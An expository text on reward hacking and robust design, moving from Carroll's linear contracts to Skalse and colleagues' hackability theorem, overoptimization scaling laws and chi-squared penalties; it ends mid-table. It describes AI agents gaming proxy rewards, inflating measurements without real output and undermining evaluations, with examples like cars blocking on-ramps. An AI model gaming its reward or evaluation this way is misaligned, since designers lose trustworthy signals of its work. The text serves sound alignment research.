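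The highest possible guarantee is 8, the buyer's gain from buying four units for 24 from a supplier whose cost is 6. The buyer could secure this by offering that single contract to every supplier, but Mishra and colleagues show that the best mechanism on the shortlist is Baron and Myerson's menu with a minimum quantity, here four units. With this menu, the buyer gains 8 from suppliers with costs of 4 or more and up to 12 from those with lower costs. Mishra and colleagues also consider longer shortlists, which include every mechanism that achieves a required fraction of the highest guarantee. The table adds the best design for a buyer who requires three-quarters of that guarantee.

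| What the buyer offers | Expected payoff under the buyer's model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Myerson's menu | 10.67 | 0 |
| Menu with a minimum of two units | 10.50 | 6 |
| Menu with a minimum of four units | 9.33 | 8 |
| Single contract, four units for 24 | 8.00 | 8 |

Raising the guarantee from 0 to 6 reduces the buyer's expected payoff by less than 2%, while raising it from 6 to 8 reduces it by another 11%. The single contract is never better than the menu with a minimum of four units and is worse whenever the cost is below 4. Similarly, senior managers in the oil and gas industry commonly approve a project only if it would remain viable at oil prices well below the current one.

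The shortlist doesn't remove the fragility that Ball and Kattwinkel describe. A supplier whose cost is 6.01 would refuse to provide four units for 24, so the guarantee of 8 fails just outside the assumed range. The buyer can protect against this by adding 1 to every payment, which covers costs up to 6.25 and lowers the guarantee to 7.

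## A contract for a worker whose options are unknown

The buyer in the procurement example knew what a supplier would deliver, but not the supplier's cost. Employers often know even less, because a worker may have options that the employer has never thought of. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) works out how such an employer should pay the worker.

The employer in this model assumes the worst only about which actions are available to the worker. The worker isn't trying to hurt the employer, but picks whichever action pays best after subtracting the cost of effort, regardless of how much is left for the employer. The worker is therefore a proxy optimizer, with pay as the proxy.

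The employer observes output but not the action behind it, so pay can depend only on output. Pay can't be negative, and both sides care only about averages. The employer knows one action the worker can take, which produces an average output of *y* and costs the worker *c*. The worker may have other actions, and the employer has no prior over them, so a contract's guarantee here is the lowest average profit it could yield, whatever those actions are.

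### The guarantee from paying a share

Suppose the employer pays a fixed share *a* of output, which economists call a linear contract. The known action earns the worker *ay* − *c*. If the worker chooses a hidden action instead, with average output *y*′ and cost *c*′, it must pay at least as well:

*ay*′ − *c*′ ≥ *ay* − *c*.

Since *c*′ can't be negative, *y*′ is at least *y* − *c*/*a*. The employer keeps the remaining share of output, so the employer's profit is at least

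(1 − *a*)(*y* − *c*/*a*).

A larger share for the worker leaves the employer less of each unit but raises the lowest output the worker would choose. The employer's guarantee is the part it keeps of each unit times that lowest output, which equals *y* + *c* − (*ay* + *c*/*a*). This is largest when *a* is the square root of *c*/*y*, and the guarantee is then (√*y* − √*c*)².

For example, suppose the known action produces 100 at a cost of 25. The best share is one-half and the guarantee is 25. In the worst case, the worker has a free action that produces 50, which earns the worker 25, as much as the known action does after its cost. The table compares this contract with others.

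| Contract | Profit if the worker takes the known action | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of output | 75 | 0 |
| 40% of output | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% of output | 50 | 25 |
| 75% of output | 25 | 16.7 |
| Bonus of 25 if output reaches 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Bonus of 50 if output reaches 100 | 50 | 25 |

An employer sure that the worker had no other options could pay the bonus of 25, which just covers the worker's cost. But suppose the worker also has a free action that produces 100 one time in 100 and nothing otherwise. It earns the worker 0.25 on average, while the known action earns nothing after costs, so the worker takes the gamble. The employer's average profit falls from 75 to 0.75, and would be closer to zero if the gamble succeeded less often.

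This bonus fails partly because it leaves the worker with nothing after costs. A 25% share does the same, and it also guarantees nothing. A bonus of 50 does as well as the best share, because a free gamble must then succeed at least half the time for the worker to choose it. But this holds only because the known action always produces exactly 100. Suppose its output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, with the same average and cost. Paying half of output still guarantees 25, since only the average matters. The best single bonus is then about 71 for an output of at least 100, and it guarantees only about 4.

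Carroll proves that some linear contract always has the highest guarantee of any payment rule. If every known action, apart from doing nothing, can lead to any possible output, only linear contracts achieve that guarantee.

### Why a straight line is best

The employer knows very little about what the worker will do, but does know that the worker's average pay will be at least what the worker would earn from the known action after costs. The employer needs to turn this minimum for pay into a minimum for profit. If the worker gets one-third of output, profit is always twice the worker's pay, so average pay of at least 400 means average profit of at least 800. Under a bonus contract, the ratio of profit to pay varies with output, and a hidden action may mostly produce the outputs where that ratio is worst for the employer.

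The proof starts from a graph of pay against output for any contract. Each action corresponds to a point showing its average output and average pay, and all these points lie in the region formed by joining every pair of points on the graph and filling in the gaps. The worker never chooses a point where pay is below the known minimum. The remaining point with the lowest profit lies on the edge of the region, so a straight line can touch the region there without cutting through it. That line is itself a contract that pays at least as much as the old one at every output, so the worker's minimum is no lower and the employer's guaranteed profit is at least as high. If the line includes a fixed payment, the employer can drop it without changing the worker's choice.

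The best contract is the same even if the employer fears just one extra action, as long as that action could be anything. Offering a menu of contracts doesn't improve the guarantee, though choosing a contract at random might. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) extends the model to randomized contracts. Assuming that output could be free is often unrealistic, but a linear contract remains best if the employer knows the minimum possible cost of each level of average output. Carroll reports in the later survey that an employer of a team has no guarantee unless each member's pay is linearly related to every other member's.

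If the worker has no hidden actions, a linear contract can earn the employer less than the best contract would. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with three known actions in which the best linear contract earns the employer 3 and the best contract of any kind earns 3.5. In the worst case with *n* known actions, the best contract earns *n* times as much as the best linear one. But the best contract is sensitive to small errors in the assumed probabilities, and it sometimes pays the worker less for better output. A linear contract is also easier to find by trial and error, because a share slightly above the best one costs the employer only slightly more.

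Carroll's result depends on the rule that pay can't be negative. Without it, the employer in the example could sell the project to the worker for 75 in advance. The worker would keep all the output and break even by taking the known action, while the employer would have 75 whatever happened.

The guarantee also shrinks if hidden actions can give the worker benefits besides pay. Suppose such a benefit could be worth up to 24, perhaps because the worker can do private jobs during paid hours. The calculation is the same as if the known action cost 24 more, so the best share rises to 70% and the guarantee falls to 9. If the benefit could reach 75, no contract would guarantee anything. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable where a worker might steal all the output.

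### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) treats an AI system's reward function as a contract between the designer and the system. A complete contract would specify the right reward for every action in every situation. People can rarely write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort and courts can't verify some facts. Reward designers face similar obstacles, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. They think designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

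Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of a robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot ignores it and may knock it over. A person with the same written contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom add implied terms. Someone who broke it might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. They conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need to draw on outside norms like these. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models, where a reward for helpfulness may favour long answers that don't help the user. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes the 2018 account as mostly conceptual, and instead treats reward design as an optimization problem with the language model as the worker.

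An AI designer is better off than an employer in one respect, because a reward in training is only a number and doesn't come out of the output. Carroll's inequality then guarantees the designer an output of at least *y* − *c*/*a*, where *c* might be a penalty for computing time. With the same figures as before, a reward of half the output guarantees 50, a reward equal to the output guarantees 75, and a reward of ten times the output guarantees 97.5. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare giving an AI system the true human utility function to selling the firm to the worker. A designer who could give the system that function would have little reason to worry about hidden actions.

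The guarantee also assumes that the worker is self-interested. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that this assumption often suits AI agents better than people, because developers train them to optimize an objective. But as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out, a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. A language model that reads about a bonus in its instructions may have no use for the money. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models respond to contracts, though in a simulated shopping task their earlier alignment sometimes overrode what the user wanted.

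When the reward is part of training, the designer can check this assumption. Carroll's argument requires only that the trained policy earn at least as much, after costs, as the known behaviour would, and the designer can measure both. Under a linear contract, a small shortfall lowers the guarantee only slightly. If the worker in the example might settle for 1 less than the best available pay, the guarantee falls from 25 to 24.

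Other contracts can be more sensitive to small departures from the worker's best action. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, study an employer who knows all the actions, with costs and output measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the worker may choose any action whose payoff to the worker is within δ of the best, the employer can lose up to about 2√δ − δ, or 0.19 when δ is 0.01, even after redesigning the contract to allow for this.

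### When pay depends on a measurement

Contract theory carries over most easily when the employer can check the true output. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a contractor who secretly chooses which language model and how much computing to use on a task. They derive the best linear contract and calibrate their model with results from two benchmarks, one of them a set of mathematics problems. When simple learning algorithms play both the client and the contractor, they settle close to the predicted behaviour.

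More often, the reward covers only part of what the designer wants. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong incentives for a measurable task can draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. A school may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because rewarding scores would encourage them to neglect creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer of a self-driving car may similarly need to weaken the reward for speed, because considerate driving is much harder to reward.

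In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI systems. Their agent divides limited resources among several aspects of quality, only some of which affect its reward. It partly follows the reward and partly shares the designer's true objective. They prove that its choice is always worse for the designer than the best possible one, and that it tends to neglect whatever the reward omits.

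But the loss may be small. Suppose two aspects matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent that gives equal weight to the reward and the true objective spends 80% of its effort on the measured aspect instead of the ideal 50%, and total quality is 5% below the maximum. If it followed the reward alone, it would put all its effort into the measured aspect, and total quality would be 29% below the maximum.

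Wang and Huang also argue that giving an agent more tools makes reward hacking worse without limit. The number of possible interactions between tools grows with the square of the number of tools, so evaluators can check an ever smaller fraction of them. But their model doesn't imply a larger loss. If the example has many equally important aspects instead of two, the loss is 5% when the reward covers half of them, 3.5% when it covers one in ten and 0.5% when it covers one in 100. The loss falls because the agent relies more on the part of the true objective that it shares when the reward covers less, so the result is reassuring only if the agent does share part of that objective.

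In this model, effort always produces some real quality. The outcome is much worse if a hidden action can raise the measurement without producing anything. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to undermine the evaluation itself, but have not proved it.

Such an action can break the guarantee in Carroll's example. Suppose the employer can't observe output and instead pays half of a measurement *m*, which is 100 for the known action. The worker will now choose a hidden action only if its *m* is at least 50, but its output could be anything. If a free action produces nothing but has an *m* of 60, it earns the worker 30, compared with 25 from the known action. The worker therefore chooses it, and the employer pays 30 and gets no output.

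Changing the pay formula doesn't help. The worker might have a free action that produces nothing but gives a reading of 100. This action would bring the same pay as the known action without the effort, so the worker would prefer it under any contract that depends only on *m*. The most the employer can guarantee is therefore zero, the same as from hiring no one.

Random measurement errors do much less damage. Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, proves that a linear contract has the best guarantee when the employer knows the average measurement for each level of effort but not how the measurements vary around it. Average pay under a linear contract depends only on the average measurement, so the variation doesn't affect the worker's choice. But the result assumes the employer knows the average for every action the worker might take, so it doesn't cover hidden actions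 that inflate that average.

An employer who can limit the inflation keeps part of the guarantee. If no action can make the measurement exceed the true output by more than 10, paying half of the measurement guarantees a profit of 15 instead of 25. Each further unit of possible inflation lowers the guarantee by one, so it falls to zero when the limit is 25. The limit has to hold for actions the employer has never seen, so testing the measurement on the known action can't establish it.

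## The theorem that almost every proxy reward can be hacked

In the contract example, a single hidden action that inflated the measurement could destroy the employer's guarantee. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that it is nearly impossible to find a proxy that is safe from such actions, in the sense that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true reward.

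Let *T*(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns, and *P*(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a stated set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

*P*(π) < *P*(π′) and *T*(π) > *T*(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Ties don't count as reversals, so an unhackable proxy may rate two policies as equal when one is better under the true reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates this definition for language models by averaging rewards over prompts and responses.

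Skalse and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The robot either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has eight possible policies. Its reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Misranked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
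| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

A proxy that rewards cleaning two of three equally valuable rooms is safe. Cleaning another rewarded room adds at least as much value as the robot could lose by neglecting the kitchen, the only unrewarded room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Roughly, a designer can leave details out if together they matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes.

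### What changes when the robot can randomize

Even the safe proxy in the first row becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the whole house with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. Its average proxy reward is 1.2 and its average true reward is 1.8. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2, so the random robot has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

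Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that almost every proxy can be hacked. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the same order, or one of them is trivial, meaning every policy earns the same amount. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, but almost nothing else about the environment.

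There is a short proof for policies that can depend on the past. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A robot can achieve any average reward in between by tossing a weighted coin to choose between these two policies. For any third policy, one weighting of the coin matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. For the robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen, these weightings are 2/3 and 1/2. If the two weightings differ, any weighting between them, such as 0.6, gives a policy that does better than the third policy on one reward and worse on the other. The weightings must therefore be equal for every policy in an unhackable pair, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

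A policy that depends only on the current state usually can't imitate such a coin toss. In a hallway, one toss at the start sends a robot steadily left or steadily right, whereas a toss at every step makes it wander. For these policies the proof relies on the fact that expected reward is linear in visit counts:

*T*(π) = sum over states *s* and actions *a* of *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*(*s*, *a*),

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the true reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *F*(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy does so on average, with later visits counting for less. The same formula gives *P*(π) from the proxy reward.

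For the cleaning robot, the visit counts are the probabilities of cleaning each room, so each policy is a point in a cube. All policies with the same true reward lie on a plane, as do all policies with the same proxy reward. If the two planes through a point cross, they divide the space around it into four wedges, and in one of them the proxy reward is higher and the true reward is lower than at the point. For example, start with a robot that cleans each room half the time. Raising the attic's probability to 0.6 and cutting the kitchen's to 0.3 increases the proxy reward from 1 to 1.1 and lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1.4.

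The wedge disappears only if the two planes coincide and both rewards increase in the same direction. The planes of a linear function are all parallel, so in that case the two rewards' planes coincide everywhere and the rewards are equivalent. The set must be open so that there is room to move in every direction. In a longer task, changing one action's probability also changes which states the robot reaches later, but Skalse and colleagues proved that an open set of policies still produces an open set of visit counts.

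Without linearity, simplified scores can be safe. Skalse's online summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives an example of two functions, one of which ignores distinctions that the other makes but never reverses them. A pass mark does the same to exam scores, since everyone who passes has a higher score than everyone who fails. But the pass mark can mislead once averages matter. If the pass mark is 5, a student who always scores 5 always passes, while a student equally likely to score 4 or 9 passes only half the time despite having a higher average, 6.5.

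Ruling out policies that training is unlikely to produce doesn't avoid the theorem, because the remaining policies can still contain an open set. This is true of the policies whose proxy reward is close to the highest possible, the policies that nearly always take the same action in each state, and the policies close to a reference policy, which represents ordinary behaviour that the designer has already checked. Keeping training near the reference policy can make the possible losses small, but it doesn't make the proxy unhackable.

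### Finite sets of policies

A finite set of policies contains no open set, and Skalse and colleagues have a more positive result for this case. For any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. A designer can find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that used to differ in value become tied. If the three rooms have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, the designer can lower the kitchen's reward from 2 to 1.5, where it ties with the bedroom's. Lowering it further would reverse their order.

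*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this result needs the extra condition that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Suppose a robot's only choice is whether to clean the whole house on zero, one or two days a week. Under any proxy, each extra day changes the total reward by the same amount, so the proxy either ranks the three policies in the true order, ranks them in the reverse order, or is trivial because it ranks them all equal. The original statement also fails whenever there are only two policies, because two points always lie on a line. The correction is minor, because most sets of policies satisfy the condition.

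But the positive result has little practical use. Skalse's summary describes the unhackable proxy as essentially a slight alteration of the true reward. A designer who could build it this way would already have the true reward and wouldn't need a proxy.

### Learned world models

An AI agent can also have the right reward but a wrong picture of its surroundings. A world model is a learned program that predicts the results of each action, so that an agent can plan or train without acting in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or they are all equally good, either according to the model or in reality.

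Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over, because expected reward isn't linear in the probabilities that a world model predicts. The newer proof uses small changes to a policy instead. If some small change raises the predicted reward and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it are a misranked pair. If no such change exists in the open set, all policies in it must have the same ranking under predicted and real reward. This argument also yields Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case.

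Reasoning about small changes also works for neural networks. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible inputs, so the policies it can represent don't contain an open set in the theorem's sense. But a misranked pair still exists if there is at least one setting of the parameters where some small adjustment raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. It would be a remarkable coincidence if an imperfect proxy had no such setting.

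For world models, a safe simplification may not exist even when the set of policies is finite. In one example, there are two states, each with two actions, only one of which earns a reward. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one state. Whatever a model predicts about movement between the states, it ranks these policies correctly, so no error in those predictions can mislead the agent. But this also means that no model can rate some of the policies as equal while keeping the rest in order. Which finite sets of policies allow safe, simplified models is still an open question.

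*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* then relaxes the definition so that small disagreements don't count. A model is ε-exploitable only if it prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probability for any set of next states, after any action in any state. No misranking of this size can occur if the agent's effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps it looks ahead, is at most

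*H* = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the model's error to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so a model 100 times as accurate allows planning only about nine times as far ahead. A simpler and slightly more cautious rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). Like the limit on inflated measurements in the contract example, δ has to hold in situations nobody has tried, so good average predictions aren't enough to establish it.

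### What a designer can conclude

The original definition of hackability does not consider how much the owner loses. Suppose the three rooms are equally valuable and the proxy rewards them 1, 1 and 0.99. This proxy is hackable once the robot can randomize, but when it misranks two policies, the owner never loses more than 0.01 by choosing the one with the higher proxy reward. With the proxy that rewards only the attic, the owner can lose nearly 2, yet under the theorem both proxies are simply hackable.

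The definition also ignores how likely training is to find the misranked policies. A misranked pair counts even if training would never reach the better policy. For example, a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward undervalues doing so. Skalse and colleagues made no assumption about the path that training takes, because researchers understand it poorly and behaviour can change suddenly along the way. They call this choice conservative and the definition "arguably too strict". They also stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimizing imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

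Even the size of the worst misranking may not indicate what will happen. Suppose the cleaning robot can also leave a tap running, which costs the owner 10, while each clean room is worth 1. Two proxies reward the rooms correctly but differ slightly on the tap:

| Proxy reward for the running tap | Largest loss in a misranked pair | True reward of the highest-scoring policy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Just under 9.9 | 3 |
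| +0.1 | Just under 10.1 | −7 |

As in the example with 1,000 outputs, a small change to one score reverses the result of a full search, although the worst misrankings are almost equally bad. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward in a set of policies from the gap that an optimizer encounters. But the proxy with the small penalty is safe only if the search is thorough. A robot that cleans every room and leaves the tap running half the time scores 2.95 out of a possible 3, but its true reward is −2.

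Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that hackability doesn't show whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. They also object to using the worst possible value as a reference point, since only a malicious agent would aim for it, and they propose two others. The baseline value is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is harmful. The orthogonal value is what the designer would get from a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random arrangement of blocks where Minecraft players had built a city.

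In one of their examples, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is halfway to catastrophe. The house is worth 0 without the robot, so by the first of these standards, the tap proxy with the small penalty is beneficial under full search and the one with the small reward is harmful. These reference points help a designer grade an outcome, but not predict which proxy will lead to it.

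A designer can make the definition more useful by applying it to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical but "particularly strict", and includes a proof that compares only the reference policy with the policy that maximizes the proxy. Definitions based on correlation also use a reference policy as the baseline.

The training method matters too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient methods, which make outputs more likely if they score above the current average. An error in an output's proxy score usually does little harm if the output still scores below the initial average, unless the output is one of the best. Errors on outputs that are very unlikely at the start also have little effect for a limited time. But in their bound, the threshold for "very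 unlikely" shrinks exponentially with training time. In a simple case, each unit of training time makes it about 22,000 times smaller.

Some errors in a proxy reward even help training. If a mediocre output is more likely at first than the best one, training on the true reward can get stuck near the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that scores the mediocre output too low can prevent this delay. Shang and colleagues proved these results for a simple kind of policy with a single input. Their experiments with language models support the general idea, but their improved measures of proxy quality sometimes predicted training results only weakly.

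Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than the theorem, which rules out one kind of guarantee but doesn't show that harm will follow. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on this stronger claim, is to limit the possible policies or the amount of optimization, and to check the trained policy before using it.

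### The comparison with voting

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same form. Apart from a few exceptions, every voting rule has at least one manipulable profile, and every proxy has at least one pair of policies that it misranks. The exceptions are seldom useful. Few designers want a dictatorship or a reward that treats all policies alike, and they don't know how to build a proxy that ranks every policy correctly. Both theorems also assume a wide range of possible preferences or policies, so a designer can sometimes escape them if voters judge candidates on a single scale or a robot has only a few fixed behaviours. Neither theorem establishes how common the bad cases are, how much harm they do or how hard they are to find.

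The voting theorem also applies directly to AI training when several people supply the ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses it to prove a limit on training methods under which no rater can gain by misreporting. This limit, too, concerns the worst case rather than the typical one. With *k* raters, the worst-case loss of any such method is at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, which rises as more people take part.

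A misranked pair is in one respect less worrying than a manipulable profile, because it does harm only if training moves behaviour towards the worse policy, whereas a manipulable profile always gives some voter a reason to lie.

It is more worrying in another respect. A lone voter in a large electorate can seldom change the result, but an optimizer changes how often each behaviour occurs during training, so a rare behaviour can become the usual one if it scores well. The share of policy pairs that a proxy misranks would therefore be a poor guide to the danger, even if someone could calculate it. Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring hackability by the probability that optimization will encounter the misranked policies, but this requires the assumptions about training that their theorem avoids.

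## How hard a flawed reward can be optimized before it fails

Since almost every proxy is hackable, designers who rely on one need to know how much they can optimize it before the true reward falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the OpenAI researchers Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this for reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

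They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, averaged over the new policy's outputs. If the new policy drops outputs that made up half of the old policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, its KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Choosing the best of *n* outputs by proxy score gives a divergence of at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 outputs and 10 for 60,000.

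As the divergence grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, as the true value did in the example with 1,000 outputs. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is close to

*d*(α − β*d*) for the best of *n* outputs, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

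Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one because it started out better, but it did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* selection to produce the same improvement or the same damage, so these curves don't give designers a universal limit on divergence. A policy can change in many ways that don't affect the reward, and a small change of the right kind can affect it a great deal. Penalizing KL divergence during training only made the policy stop moving earlier. The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their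 training settings.

### More data, better judges

The rise and fall also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A designer has *M* comparisons between responses and allows a KL divergence of at most *K*. If a fraction *p* of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

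σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The limit has two parts because a policy with divergence *K* can do roughly as well as picking the best of *e*ᴷ responses, while *M* comparisons give information about at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. Once *K* exceeds roughly the logarithm of that relevant number, more optimization can't raise the limit. If one response in 100 is relevant, 600 comparisons justify a divergence of about 2.6, and 300,000 justify about 8.7. So 500 times as much data raises the highest possible gain by only 84%.

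Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and much smaller proxies. Each proxy's best gold score grew roughly with the square root of log *M*, and this formula explained at least 97% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted about as well. The rule predicts how high the true reward will peak and when further optimization becomes useless, but not how steeply the reward falls afterwards. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, without training a policy.

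A proxy's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how well it withstands optimization. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used language models as judges of short stories, with a larger judge as the gold standard. Training one judge to reason before giving its verdict raised its agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%. A writing model that learned from the trained judge reached a gold rating of 803 but finished the run at 501, lower than the 542 it finished at when it learned from the untrained judge.

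Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that reasoned, but they produced better writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Their gold judge is also a model, which agreed with readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, and a smaller test with another judge was inconclusive. Still, checking only the judge's accuracy on existing stories would not have revealed the fall from 803 to 501.

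### Correlation with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that designers choose a proxy that tracks the true objective under the ordinary behaviour of a reference policy. In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the true objective is to shorten everyone's journey. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to maximize average speed makes the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

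Laidlaw and colleagues define a correlated proxy as one whose correlation *r* with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, so that the designer would have done better to keep the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. A decline in true reward counts as hacking only if it falls below the reference policy's level. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* curve, true reward falls back to that level at four times the peak's KL divergence.

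To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize departures from the reference policy, measured by the chi-squared divergence (χ²) instead of KL. For each state and action, they take the ratio of the share of time the new policy spends there to the reference policy's share. The chi-squared divergence is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus one. It is 1 for a policy restricted to half of the reference policy's behaviour and 0.5 for one restricted to two-thirds of it.

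Let *g* be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy. If gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ [*g* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)] / *r*.

A designer can't maximize the true gain directly, but can maximize the right-hand side by training on the proxy with a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². The penalty has to be larger when the correlation is weaker.

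This penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. First, it uses the chi-squared divergence, which is much more sensitive than the usual KL divergence to behaviour that was rare before training. If training turns something that happened once in a million steps into something that happens once in 100, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. Second, the usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each state, while the new one compares how often they visit each state and action. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step and still send the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in the true reward in general. The two comparisons are equivalent for a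 chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for agents that act over many steps.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. Two were the traffic and diabetes environments. The third was a pandemic simulator whose proxy ignored the political consequences of lockdowns, and the fourth was a small grid world where a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato plant look watered. In the fifth, a language model was trained on a small reward model, and a larger one supplied the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

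| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
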